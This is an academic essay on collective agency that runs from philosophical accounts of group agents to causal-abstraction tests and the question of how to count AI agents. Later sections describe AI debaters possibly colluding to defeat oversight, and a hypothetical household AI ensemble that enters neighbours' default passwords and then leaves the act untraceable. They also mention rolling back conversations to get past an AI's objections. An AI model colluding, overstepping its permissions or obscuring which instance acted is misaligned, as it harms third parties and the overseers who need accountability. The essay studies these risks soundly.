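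The voting paradox gives Pettit a good reply to Hobbes, because majority votes can be inconsistent with one another. In reply to the view that groups are theoretical fictions, Pettit follows Dennett in holding that a system is an agent if we can successfully interpret it as one. List thinks successful interpretation is good evidence of agency but doesn't guarantee it.

Moen replies with a case in which interpreting the group as an agent fails. Suppose all three directors believe that the cable is badly worn, but Bruno and Clara vote that it is not, because they want to keep the lift open. The board will then officially hold that the cable is not badly worn, although nobody on it believes this. We can make sense of this judgment from what Bruno and Clara wanted, but not from the evidence that the board's members have. Moen adds that neurons do not behave strategically, so List and Pettit's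 comparison fails.

The case shows that anyone investigating an accident in that lift should look beyond the board's minutes, but not that the board isn't an agent. People also ignore good evidence when they want something badly enough, and they are still agents. Moen's principle also adds a requirement to the usual definition of an agent, which a system can meet even if we could also explain its behaviour by studying its parts. If biologists discovered that our brains contained millions of tiny strategists, we would not conclude that people had never been agents.

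Moen's argument is more effective against the claim that a group controls its own judgments independently of its members. How far a collection behaves as a single agent is partly an empirical question, and researchers have tried to answer it with causal tests. If Moen is right, there is no fact about whether the hired engineers are part of the company as an agent. An insurer might include them and a tax office might not, and both could be right for their own purposes.

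### A single point of view

Rovane (2017) argues in *Is group agency a social phenomenon?* that there is an agent wherever there is a commitment to overall rational unity. An agent with this commitment tries to resolve conflicts among its beliefs, accept what its beliefs imply, and rank its options without cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. It works out what would be best given everything it thinks.

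An agent can fail to live up to a commitment in Rovane's sense and still have it, as long as it treats the failure as a reason to criticise itself. A commitment is therefore more than a tendency to behave in a certain way. A board that discovers a contradiction in its policies and sets out to fix it may therefore be an agent, and is a much stronger candidate than one that notices the contradiction and does not care.

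In Rovane's theory, agents can be larger or smaller than a human being. She thinks nobody is born an agent, and that people achieve rational unity by taking on projects that require it. Such a project may involve a whole human life, part of one, or parts of several.

Rovane's example is a philosophy department that has to decide what to require of its PhD students. If its members just voted, the department could only explain a requirement to a student by saying how the vote went. Its members can instead pool all their thoughts about the curriculum and work out what these support together. The department will then have reasons for its decision, even if they do not match any one member's reasoning. She holds that the pooled thoughts belong to the department's point of view, while the professors' thoughts about their marriages or their own research belong to other agents, each slightly smaller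 than a human being. She calls this division rational fragmentation and does not consider it a failure of rationality.

On this view, a group agent usually isn't several human-sized agents working together. Rovane allows one clear exception, based on Jean-Jacques Rousseau's idea of the general will. If citizens form a political community purely as a means to their own ends, each can remain a whole agent while also being part of a larger one.

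Christine Korsgaard objects that a human being has only one body to act with and so has to be unified as an agent. Rovane replies that physical co-ordination is not rational unity. She cites Thomas Nagel's discussion of patients who soon regained normal co-ordination, without deliberating about it, after surgeons separated their brain hemispheres. This is a fair reply about how people move, but conflicts over how to use a body are harder to explain. If Clara has to choose between a board meeting and her daughter's school play, she will probably weigh her reasons for attending each. Her thoughts about the company and her family then enter into one deliberation, which suggests that Clara is a single agent. Rovane's claim that people can be fragmented withstands this objection better than her claim that members of group agents typically are.

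On Rovane's account, some of a person's thoughts can be part of a group agent while others are not. Asha's thoughts about lift cables are part of the company, but her holiday plans are not. A hired engineer who helps work out what the company should do, given everything it knows and wants, is contributing to its point of view. An engineer who measures a cable for a fee may only be helping the company. Rovane compares this kind of help to that of a parent who has a reason to help a child master ballet but no reason to master it themselves.

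The auditor should count as outside the company, because an auditor's job is to judge the accounts by independent standards, not to work out what would be best for the company. The company can still adopt the auditor's findings. Rovane argues that nobody can deliberate from someone else's commitments, because using a consideration in one's own deliberation means adopting it. If the board accepts the auditor's finding that the accounts overstate the company's income, the finding becomes one of the company's beliefs, but the auditor does not become part of the company.

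In *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, Lewis-Martin (2022) objects that Rovane cannot distinguish the real members of a political party from supporters who try to persuade their friends to vote for it. Rovane could answer that membership depends on whether the supporters are deliberating from the party's point of view or their own. But that is hard to find out, because two engineers could send a company identical reports, one as part of the company's deliberation and the other as an outsider helping for a fee.

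### Parts that keep each other going

Lewis-Martin proposes a test based on enactivism, an approach to the mind that begins with how living things maintain themselves. The test does not depend on anyone's thoughts. Enactivists hold that an agent must be an individual, distinct from its surroundings, that acts on them according to goals or norms. Lewis-Martin concentrates on what makes a group an individual and gives two conditions.

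*Operational closure* means that a system's processes produce and sustain each other. If process A sustains B, B sustains C, and C sustains A, then A, B and C form a closed system. A plant's roots, stem and leaves are an example. The sun also sustains the plant, but the plant does not sustain the sun, so the sun is outside the system.

*Precariousness* means that each process would stop or run down without the others' support. This rules out a crystal, which does not have to do anything to persist once it has formed.

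Lewis-Martin tests these conditions on John and Jane, an example from the philosopher Raimo Tuomela. Tuomela counts them as a group agent if they jointly intend to paint their house. Lewis-Martin disagrees, because if John hurts himself, Jane can carry on painting. But if they start a business in which John finds the customers and Jane does the painting, each role depends on the other, and there may be a group agent. If John leaves and Jane takes over his role, Jane is the only agent left.

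The test also counts as an agent a group that List and Pettit exclude: people on a beach who form a human chain to get a lifebelt to a drowning swimmer. List and Pettit say the chain has no single system of belief and desire. Lewis-Martin replies that the chain is an agent, if only for a few minutes, because its members depend on each other and their activity has a goal.

These verdicts are hard to reconcile. Lewis-Martin says that the chain is an agent because it breaks if someone in the middle lets go. By that standard, John and Jane would become an agent whenever one had to hold the ladder for the other. Closure can also exist without anything that looks like a single agent. A farmer, a miller and a baker may each depend on the other two for their livelihood without having any common policy. Lewis-Martin could reply that the three are at most an individual, because an agent must also act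 as a whole towards a goal. But then closure settles only where a possible agent ends, and the other conditions have to determine whether it is one.

He also denies that agents need minds, and counts plants and bacteria as agents. List and Pettit's definition is narrower, since it requires an agent to have representations. The disagreement about the human chain may therefore partly be about how to use the word "agent".

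The test has the advantage of not assuming that the parts of a group are people. Lewis-Martin points out that software and machines already do much of the work of large organisations, and he thinks a group agent could in principle have no human members. In the lift company, repairs bring in fees, the fees pay wages, and the wages keep the repairs going. The software that schedules the repairs is as much a part of this loop as the employees who carry them out. The hired engineers are equally part of it, as long as the company depends on their work.

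Lewis-Martin says a business's customers are not part of it, but his test may not exclude them. The customers' payments, unlike the sun, depend on the company, because customers will stop paying if it no longer maintains the lifts. His account of a university also seems to include its students among the parts that sustain each other.

The auditor raises the same problem. If the company could not trade without audited accounts, the audit would keep the company going, and the company's fees would keep the audit going. The test would then count the auditor as part of the company, even though the auditor's job depends on being independent of it. Lewis-Martin could answer that the audit firm has other clients and would survive without this one. But most of the company's employees could also find other jobs. In either case, the work for this company would end, and on his account the system is made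 up of processes. The test is therefore better at identifying what the company needs to survive than at separating the company from those who check it.

### Working inside a structure

Hess (2023), in *Re-bunking corporate agency*, argues that a corporate agent is a material thing scattered across its members, and that it is no less material for being scattered or for depending on voluntary participation. Hess also rejects the charge that a corporate agent's beliefs and aims are just its members' beliefs and aims counted a second time.

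According to Hess, a social structure unites the members of a corporate agent. Pankratz (2026), in *Grounded Corporate Agents with Emergent+ Capacities*, explains that this structure is a network of relationships that shapes how members think, communicate and act. It unites them only if they take part in it. Their continuing willingness to fill their roles holds the corporate agent together, much as physical bonds hold a body together. The structure also gives the corporate agent a point of view that no member, including the chief executive, fully occupies.

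Pankratz thinks List and Pettit pay too much attention to official procedures and too little to unwritten practices. The lift company's handbook might allow any engineer to close an unsafe lift. But if all the engineers have learned that closing one on a Friday gets them into trouble, the company's actual policy is different, even though no one voted for it.

Hess draws the clearest boundary. Everyone embedded in the workforce is a member, including support staff, but outside consultants are not, "however essential and effective their influence may be". The auditor is therefore outside the company, as is an engineer hired for an afternoon. But an engineer who has worked there every week for five years, trains new staff and knows which rules people ignore seems to be embedded, even if the contract says "self-employed". This is a sensible answer, but being embedded is a matter of degree, so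 Hess's criterion will give no definite answer for some engineers.

Epstein applies the idea of grounding to facts. Pankratz applies it to things, and argues that the members ground the corporate agent. This is meant to explain why the company exists at all, which is a stronger claim than that the company cannot change unless something about its members changes. The example is Ströck, an Austrian bakery chain. It can sign contracts and pursue long-term plans only because people fill its roles, but it persists when individual employees leave.

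Pankratz also says that grounds are sufficient for what they ground. If so, the members cannot be the whole ground of a group, because the same people could exist without ever having met. The ground has to be their participation in the structure, as Pankratz often puts it. Even that may not be enough to ground Ströck, which also depends on company law, unlike the group of five strangers on the island.

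Pankratz introduces a relation called *emergence+* to explain how a company can do things that its members cannot. A company's capacities are emergent+ if they depend on how its members are organised, belong to the company as a whole, and cannot be fully explained by the members' own capacities. Emergence+ is meant to be stronger than the way a flock's patterns emerge from the behaviour of individual birds, since those patterns are merely hard to predict. But Pankratz does not want to claim that a company's capacities are impossible, even in principle, to derive from facts about its members, as some philosophers think consciousness is impossible to derive from facts about the brain.

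Moen could accept most of this. Emergence+ rules out explanations that ignore how members are organised, but his explanation of the board's decision includes the voting procedure, the agenda and what the directors expect of each other, as well as what each director can do alone. He and Hess could agree about who set the agenda, which procedure the board used and why Bruno voted as he did, and still disagree about whether the company itself believed that the lift was safe.

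## Can one test whether a collection behaves as a single agent?

We can test whether we predict the lift company's behaviour correctly when we treat it as one agent, though it may be impossible to settle whether the company has beliefs of its own. If cables double in price or the fines for accidents go up, an agent with the company's aims would change its plans in certain ways, and we can check whether the company does.

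Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) formalize this idea mathematically in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They treat a group as a collective agent when one can predict what it does by viewing its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. Its members need not share intentions or think about each other, so both a school of fish and a board could qualify. They do not claim that this is all there is to agency.

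### Agents adapt

A causal model lists some variables and specifies how each depends on the others. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a room with two light bulbs and a window. An intervention changes a variable from outside, as when someone removes a bulb, and the model predicts what will happen to the light. We could not predict this from correlations alone. If people switch the bulbs on at dusk, the room may often be darker when the bulbs are on, but removing them would not brighten it.

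Interventions help to distinguish agents from things that merely happen to be useful. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) compare a firm that sets its price to maximise profit with a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The firm would probably change its price if it knew that customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. They propose, roughly, that a system is an agent if it would have behaved differently if its actions had different effects.

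The simplest example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. The mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it heads left, the chance is 0.3. If the experimenter instead usually puts the cheese on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, a mouse that wants cheese will start heading left.

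To represent such changes, Kenton and colleagues pair each variable with a *mechanism*, the rule that governs it. One variable records which way the mouse goes today, and its mechanism is the mouse's rule for choosing. The experimenter intervenes on the mechanism for the cheese and checks whether the mouse's rule changes in response.

A causal game adds decisions and utilities to a causal model. In the version that Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) developed in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, a decision has no probability distribution until an agent chooses one. A *rationality relation* specifies which rules an agent could reasonably adopt in given circumstances. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly use *best response*, on which an agent adopts a rule with the highest expected utility, given everyone else's rules. Let a context *c* fix all the other mechanisms, and let *F*(*c*) be the rule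 that the system adopts in that context. The system is an agent with utility function *U* if, for every *c*,

*F*(*c*) ∈ argmaxₛ E[*U* | *s*, *c*],

where *s* ranges over the rules it could have adopted. The words "for every *c*" exclude the rock, at least if *U* rewards blocking the pipe, because the rock does the best possible thing for one width of pipe only.

### When a simpler model is good enough

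A litre of gas contains around 10²² molecules, but we can predict the effects of heating it from its temperature and pressure alone. Total cholesterol summarises its parts less successfully. Rubenstein and colleagues recount that diet experiments gave conflicting results about whether raising total cholesterol caused heart disease. The total is the sum of LDL, which is bad for the heart, and HDL, which is good for it, so two diets can raise it equally and have opposite effects on the heart.

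Causal abstraction makes this difference precise. Let *L*(*i*) be the distribution of outcomes in a detailed, low-level model after an intervention *i*, and let *H*(*j*) be the distribution in a simpler, high-level model after an intervention *j*. One map, τ, translates low-level outcomes into high-level ones, and another, ω, translates interventions. The high-level model is a valid abstraction if

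τ(*L*(*i*)) = *H*(ω(*i*))

for every intervention that ω translates, including doing nothing. In the case of the gas, we could work out how heating changes the motion of every molecule and then calculate the temperature, or we could predict the temperature directly, and the answers would agree. If a game has several equilibria, the two models have to agree on all of them. Jørgensen and colleagues call an abstraction *strong* if every high-level intervention also corresponds to at least one low-level intervention.

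On their account, several low-level agents form a collective agent when a valid high-level model replaces them with a single decision-maker whose rule responds rationally to some utility function in every context.

### The actor and the critic

Actor-critic systems are a standard design in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The critic is trained to predict accurately how much reward each action would bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. Neither aims at the reward itself, because the critic does just as well by correctly predicting failure and the actor follows only the critic's predictions.

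Suppose that such a system chooses between two routes for a delivery van, and that the reward is a tip. Customers tip with one probability in the morning and another in the afternoon, and each route gives the van a certain chance of arriving in the afternoon. Write *m* and *a* for the chances of a tip in the morning and the afternoon, and *s* for a route's chance of an afternoon arrival. The critic's best prediction for that route is

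*m*(1 − *s*) + *as*.

| Situation | Chance of a tip, morning / afternoon | Chance of afternoon arrival, route A / route B | Critic's prediction, A / B | Actor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.2 / 0.9 | 0.3 / 0.6 | 0.41 / 0.62 | B |
| A new road speeds up route B | 0.2 / 0.9 | 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.41 / 0.27 | A |
| Customers are now at home in the morning | 0.9 / 0.2 | 0.3 / 0.6 | 0.69 / 0.48 | A |

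The critic's prediction equals the expected tip, so the actor always chooses the same route as a single agent that wanted tips. Jørgensen and colleagues prove this for a general one-step system with two actions and two states. The high-level model contains an action, a state and a reward but no critic. It is a strong abstraction of the original system, and its only decision-maker is a best-response agent whose utility is the reward.

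This solves a puzzle about incentives that Kenton and colleagues credit to Christiano. If we draw the critic as the system's only agent, a standard method of analysis implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state or the reward, although it plainly tries to influence both. They suggested that we could also draw the system as a single agent that pursues reward, and the later proof explains why this is legitimate.

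The pair acts as one agent only while the critic updates its predictions as conditions change. If someone freezes those predictions at 0.41 and 0.62 and then opens the new road, the actor will keep choosing route B. The high-level model does not cover this case because it has no variable for the critic. We can therefore treat the pair as a single agent when predicting the effects of new roads or different tipping habits, but not when predicting the effects of tampering with one of its parts.

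### Two people who want the same thing

The actor and the critic form a collective agent even though their goals differ. The appendix to *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* contains a game in which two agents have identical goals but do not form a collective agent.

Two friends want to meet at one of two cafés. Meeting at the first is worth 1 to each, meeting at the second is worth 2, and missing each other is worth nothing. If both are at the first café, neither gains by moving alone, so staying there is a best response for each. A single agent that controlled both friends would always send them to the second café. The low-level model therefore has two equilibria while the high-level model has one, so the abstraction fails.

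It succeeds if the friends reason differently. Under *first-mover rationality*, each friend assumes the other will adapt, so both pick the second café and the pair behaves like one agent. Whether agents form a collective agent can therefore depend on how they reason about each other as well as on what they want.

Kenton and colleagues' method for finding agents goes wrong in a similar case. It groups decisions by the utilities they serve, so when a human and a robot share a utility function, it assigns all their decisions to one agent. They count this as a mistake, which occurs because the case violates one of the method's assumptions.

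### Goals that explain nothing

If a utility function gives every possible outcome the same score, every action is as good as any other, so even a rock acts rationally relative to it. Jørgensen and colleagues accept that anything counts as an agent if we allow such functions. Treating a rock as an agent that is indifferent to everything leads to no false predictions, but it doesn't help us predict anything useful.

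They therefore define a *non-trivial* agent as one that also behaves differently in at least two contexts when given the same information. The rock fails this condition because it always does the same thing.

This requirement excludes things that never adapt, but it does not exclude empty goals. Suppose a board switches between closing worn lifts and leaving them open whenever the price of tea changes. It behaves differently in different contexts, and everything it does is a best response to a constant utility function, which values all outcomes equally. The board therefore meets the definition of a non-trivial agent, even though its goal explains none of its behaviour. A better safeguard is to specify the utility function before the test and check how much behaviour it rules out. For example, the hypothesis that a company wants to avoid fines rules out a good deal, because it implies that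 the company will inspect its lifts more often if fines go up.

Even a goal with content can be hard to identify. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse that runs to some cheese wants that piece, any cheese or just relief from hunger. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that we can measure only how well a formal model fits a system.

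We can answer some of these questions if we can intervene. In the first two rows of the table above, the delivery system might want tips or might want to arrive in the afternoon, since both goals lead to the same choices. In the third row the two goals lead to different choices, and the system chooses tips. Some finer distinctions will always remain untested, as they do with people.

### Parts that never adapt

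The main practical concern behind this work is that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form an agent with goals that none of them has. Jørgensen and colleagues prove a proposition that rules this out in some cases. Take a strong abstraction and one decision in its high-level model. That decision does not belong to a non-trivial agent if two assumptions hold:

1. The translation never merges different low-level versions of the information that feeds into the decision.
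2. The low-level mechanisms behind the decision are independent, meaning that each stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms.

The proof compares any two high-level contexts. Because the abstraction is strong, each context results from some low-level intervention. The second assumption ensures that the low-level parts respond to their information in the same way in both contexts. The first assumption ensures that this remains true after translation, so the high-level decision follows the same rule in both contexts.

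A device that turns on a heater when a room is cold and a fan when it is hot shows why the first assumption matters. Its rule never changes, but suppose our high-level model records only whether the room is "uncomfortable", which merges cold and hot. The device responds to discomfort by heating in winter and cooling in summer, so it will look as if it has adapted its policy to the season.

The second assumption limits the proposition more severely. A part that never changes its rule is not a non-trivial agent, so the proposition does not apply to groups whose members are non-trivial agents, such as a board of directors. The proposition shows that parts that never adapt cannot make up a whole that adapts, unless our description leaves out some of the information they use. Jørgensen and colleagues present it as a first example and say the field needs a more complete theory.

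### Five countries vote on pollution

Few real groups will match a single agent exactly, but researchers can measure how far a high-level model's predictions are from what the low-level model produces. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) also describes this approach. Jørgensen and colleagues use it in a simulation of 1,000 citizens divided among five countries, the smallest with 99 citizens and the largest with 412.

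Each country votes on how much to pollute. If country *c* pollutes by *q*ᶜ and the world total is *Q*, then citizen *i* of that country has the utility

*aq*ᶜ − *b*(*q*ᶜ)² − *dQ*²,

where *a*, *b* and *d* differ from citizen to citizen. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world's. The interventions lower *a* for some citizens, as a tax or a campaign might.

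The simulation compares three voting mechanisms. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility for its citizens. In median voting, the country adopts the median of its citizens' preferred levels. In the random dictator mechanism, a randomly chosen citizen decides.

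The high-level model treats each country as a single agent with a utility function of the same form as a citizen's. A neural network learns to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' utility functions. The researchers train it on 1,000 interventions and test it on 500 new ones. The baseline always predicts the pollution that would occur without intervention. The errors below are mean absolute errors, summed over the five countries.

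| Mechanism | Error when countries are agents | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The researchers could prove in advance that a VCG country is exactly an agent of the kind the model assumes, because adding up the citizens' utilities gives a function of the same form. The VCG result confirms this, and the remaining error of 0.062 comes from imperfect learning. The median voting result is more informative because treating the country as an agent still predicted its pollution well, even though nobody had a formula for the country's utility function.

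The random dictator's score is harder to interpret. In any one vote the country acts on the wishes of one citizen, who is an agent, but a different citizen may decide the next vote. That is a reason to deny that the country has stable goals. However, the score also penalises randomness itself. A goalkeeper who dives left or right at random because that is the best strategy would also be hard to predict.

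There is a more general problem with the scores. At the high level, the model predicts that country *c* will pollute by

*q*ᶜ = αᶜ/2 − δᶜ*Q*,

where αᶜ reflects how much the country likes its own pollution and δᶜ how much it minds the world's. The researchers estimate δᶜ beforehand and keep it fixed, but the network can choose a new αᶜ for every intervention. For any pollution levels whatever, setting αᶜ = 2(*q*ᶜ + δᶜ*Q*) makes the formula return exactly those levels. The network could therefore reproduce any outcome that depends predictably on citizens' preferences, whether or not the countries were pursuing anything. The low errors on new interventions show that there is a pattern to learn, but not that it is the pattern of an agent.

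Letting αᶜ depend only on country *c*'s own citizens would make the test stricter. A tax in one country could then affect another country's pollution only through the world total, and only by the amount that the second country's utility function implies. VCG countries would pass because they are agents of this kind. Median voting might also do well, but the published scores are not enough to tell.

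A similar problem affects causal abstraction more widely. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that any neural network can be mapped onto any algorithm, under reasonable assumptions, if the translation can be as complicated as one likes. They also found perfect matches between an algorithm for a grammatical task and language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) observes that such a contrived translation still looks impeccable on a minimal view of causal explanation. Jørgensen and colleagues leave ω almost unrestricted in their definition because they think further limits should depend on the context. That is reasonable, but anyone who reports a collective agent then also has to defend the translation they used.

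### Which grouping, and what is it made of?

VCG voting can be simulated accurately with either 1,000 citizen agents or five country agents. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries and that any attribution of agency depends on a choice of reference frame. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system.

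A proposed grouping can fail the test once we have chosen the variables and limited the translation, so the objection is too strong if it implies that all groupings are equally good. All the left-handed citizens of the five countries, for example, would probably make a poor agent, since they have no pollution level to choose. But several groupings can pass. A model of the lift company that includes its hired engineers may predict the company's response to higher fines just as well as a model that treats them as part of its surroundings. The test then gives us no reason to prefer one boundary to the other.

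Passing the test also does not settle what a collective agent is made of. We could replace the actor and the critic with a single program that calculates expected tips directly, and the high-level model would not change. The test does not settle whether outside conditions matter either, since the nine actors whom nobody appointed could fit the same model of decision-making as the justices.

Corver (2025), in *Explaining collective agency*, argues against treating collectives as black boxes. He thinks the primary evidence for what a collective believes and intends should be what its members believe and intend. For example, Moen's directors vote against what they believe about the cable. Their board may just look mistaken from outside, and asking the directors what they believed would correct this. Corver's proposal is less help with the actor and the critic. Knowing that one aims for high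 predictions and the other for accurate ones does not immediately reveal that the pair pursues reward, so we also need to know how they work together.

### Groups of language models

Jørgensen and colleagues ran no experiments on language models, but they suggest two uses for the theory in an appendix. One is in *debate*, a safety method in which two models argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. If the models colluded, they could become a collective agent with some other aim, and the method's guarantees could break down. The other use is to look for unintended goals in networks of models that interact through messages, shared memory or a shared environment.

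The appendix proposes that results like the proposition about parts that never adapt could help to rule out collusion. A model with frozen weights and a fixed prompt may follow one unchanging rule that maps text to text, so the proposition could apply. But then no debater would be a non-trivial agent either, and the result would offer little reassurance about collusion in the ordinary sense. If we include the training that shaped the models, their rules do depend on other things, and the proposition no longer applies. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about a thermostat. It would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. The thermostat therefore counts as an agent only together with the process that created it.

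*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested groups of language models with a measure that does not involve utility functions. In the main experiments, ten copies of GPT-4.1 each named a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The copies could not communicate and were not told the size of the group. The only feedback after each round was whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond to "too low" by adding 2, the total rises by 20 and may overshoot, so they do better if they behave differently from one another.

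Riedl looked for *synergy*, which is information about the group's future that its members provide jointly but not individually. One of his measures compares how well the group's current error *V* predicts its next error *V*′ with how well each member's guess *X*ₖ does so alone:

*I*(*V*; *V*′) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ; *V*′).

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive result is a sign of synergy, but overlap between the members' information can hide synergy.

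Groups with plain instructions had strong synergy over time but little coordination between members. When Riedl gave each model a persona (a name, an occupation and a personality), stable differences appeared between the members. When he also told them to think about what the others might do, their differences complemented each other in ways that served the task. He describes these last groups as integrated, goal-directed units.

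The plain groups show that synergy is not enough for agency, since their members' guesses were linked without working towards the target. Riedl therefore also measures how much sets of three members jointly reveal about the group's future error. But he set the target himself, so his method tests whether a group has organised itself around a known goal. It would not reveal a goal nobody had thought of, which is what worries Jørgensen and colleagues. To find such a goal, researchers would have to change the effects of the group's actions, as in the delivery example, and see which outcomes the group still brings about.

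## How many agents are there in a system built from several models?

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household in 2030 with slow internet. The owner lets an AI agent called Claude 6.1-Agent fix it. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network, and others consult a service that runs on another company's model, GPT-7. A cluster of small, cheap Qwen models probes the router and looks for nearby access points. Alexa, which manages the house's devices, coordinates with them and announces twenty minutes later that connectivity can improve by 60%.

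Three months later, two FBI agents knock on the door. The house has been using its neighbours' internet connections, including one that belongs to a defence contractor. Some AI had entered default passwords, which is a crime even though nobody hacked anything in the usual sense. The Qwens had consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service. Something identifying itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had approved one of the routes. Alexa, Claude and GPT-7 all report that they followed the owner's instructions. The Qwens no longer exist, and nobody claims build 3847.20b, which could be one of the eighteen Claudes or a nineteenth.

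Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors there are in this story. An investigator at the lift company could start from a list of people and work out which of them acted together. In the AI case, we would first have to decide what to put on the list.

### Five ways to count

Listing the machines a system runs on would not help much in counting its agents. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, point out that a single conversation can run in New York, then Texas, then California, while one chip handles many conversations at once. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares this with an online shopping cart, which runs on many servers but is still one cart that a customer can fill and empty.

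An instance can move between machines. A *thread* is a conversation that one instance can take over from another, for example when a service switches to a stronger model halfway through. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to virtual entities tied to threads, not to models or pieces of hardware. The other candidates for the agent are the weights, a model together with its scaffold, and the whole ensemble.

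The table applies each of these strictly to the Claudes. "Merge" means that one new instance reads the records of two old ones and carries on for both, and the old ones then stop.

| Unit | Claudes in the story | Start another copy | Update the weights | Merge two instances | Shut one instance down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | No change | A new agent replaces the old one | No change | No change while any copy of the weights exists |
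| Instance | 18 | One more | The old agents end and new ones begin | Two end and one begins | One fewer |
| Thread | 18 | One more | No change if the conversations continue | Unclear, since the new instance continues both | No change if another instance takes over, otherwise one fewer |
| Model plus scaffold | From 1 to 18, depending on whether they share memory and tools | No change if the copy joins an existing scaffold, one more if it gets its own | Unclear, since only one half has changed | No change if both had the same scaffold | No change if the scaffold keeps working |
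| Whole ensemble | 1, which also includes the other models | No change | No change | No change | No change unless too little is left to do the job |

Weights are easy to count but make an odd agent. They don't change during a conversation, even if one Claude instance learns that an access point belongs to a defence contractor. The same weights can also produce very different behaviour in different contexts. Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers rejects the model as a candidate partly for these reasons.

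Beckmann and Butlin prefer instances to threads, and an experiment with rhyme illustrates their reason. Researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with one ending in "grab it". Claude wrote a line ending in "rabbit", and an internal representation of that word was active before it began the line. If a different model had taken over after the first two words, it could have read those words but would not have inherited the representation, and it might have ended the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains two minds, one after the other. If the same model had moved to another server, it would have rebuilt almost the same internal state by rereading the conversation. They allow that one could describe this as either one interrupted instance or two instances.

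This is a good argument about minds, but it is less persuasive about agents. The US Supreme Court keeps its doctrines when a justice retires, although the successor inherits none of the justice's brain states and has to read the old opinions. If written records can carry a court's commitments from one person to another, a transcript might carry an AI agent's commitments from one model to another. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) goes further and argues that a character in a conversation can remain psychologically continuous even if several models take turns producing it.

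A transcript can also omit instructions that shape an agent's behaviour. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines a deployment in which some agents with assigned personas went back to introducing themselves as Claude, an AI assistant, because of how the scaffold handled their prompts and sessions. The paper concludes that a continuing conversation does not show that the same agent is still active, and that these hidden prompt and session settings are part of the agent's behavioural state. It covers only one model family and one deployment, but any system that keeps instructions outside the visible conversation could have the same problem. This finding favours counting a model together with its scaffold.

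*This Is So Claude!* (2026) discusses a longer list that also includes lineage, roughly a series of related models, and character. Beckmann and Butlin take character seriously because a model can settle into a stable *persona* with its own values, and can leave it during a conversation. They consider counting a new mind whenever the persona changes, or counting one mind for each persona that a model supports, however many instances adopt it. In the story, the second option would make the eighteen Claudes one mind as long as they were all acting as the usual helpful assistant. Build 3847.20b would be a different mind if somebody had talked it into a malicious persona. A drawback is that one mind could believe both that a network is open to the public and that it is not, if two instances had read different things. Beckmann and Butlin reply that people also believe different things at different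 times, but a person usually notices the conflict, whereas two instances that never communicate can't.

### Copies and branches

Arbel and colleagues note that someone who copies an AI agent has to choose what to copy. Copying only the weights produces an agent with no information about the job. One can also copy the original agent's initial instructions, or its entire conversation so far.

Copying the conversation creates a branch. Suppose that instance *X* spends ten minutes on the network problem, and the scaffold then makes two instances, *Y* and *Z*, that both continue from there. *Y* asks the neighbours for permission to use their networks, and *Z* enters a default password. It is tempting to say that *X* has survived as both, but this leads to a contradiction:

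1. If *X* = *Y* and *X* = *Z*, then *Y* = *Z*.
2. *Z* entered the password and *Y* did not.
3. So, by Leibniz's Law, *Y* is not *Z*.

*X* can therefore be at most one of them, and neither is a better candidate than the other. We could say that *X* has ended, although nothing has gone wrong for it. David Lewis argued that when a person splits in two, there were two people all along who shared their earlier stages, as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac. But then the number of agents at noon depends on whether anyone made a copy at one o'clock. Or we could choose a unit that copying does not divide, such as the weights or the ensemble, and stop trying to say which instance is which.

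An investigator may be able to avoid the question. If *X* had already decided to use default passwords, *Y* probably inherited the plan and is worth checking. If *Z* came up with the plan after the branch, *Y* is not implicated. Either way, the investigator needs to know when the plan arose and which instances have it now, and can find this out without deciding which one is the original.

Branches also change how an AI can deal with people. *The Artificial Self* gives the example of an AI negotiating with someone who can roll the conversation back to an earlier point. If the AI pushes back, the negotiator learns what it objects to, rolls it back and tries again with a version that doesn't remember the first attempt. The negotiator has dealt with several agents if we count instances, but from the final transcript alone there seems to have been a single agent that never objected.

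### Counting by beliefs and desires

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that we might want to establish for build 3847.20b. *Thin identity* connects an AI's action to the human responsible for it, while *thick identity* separates AI agents from one another by their stable, coherent goals.

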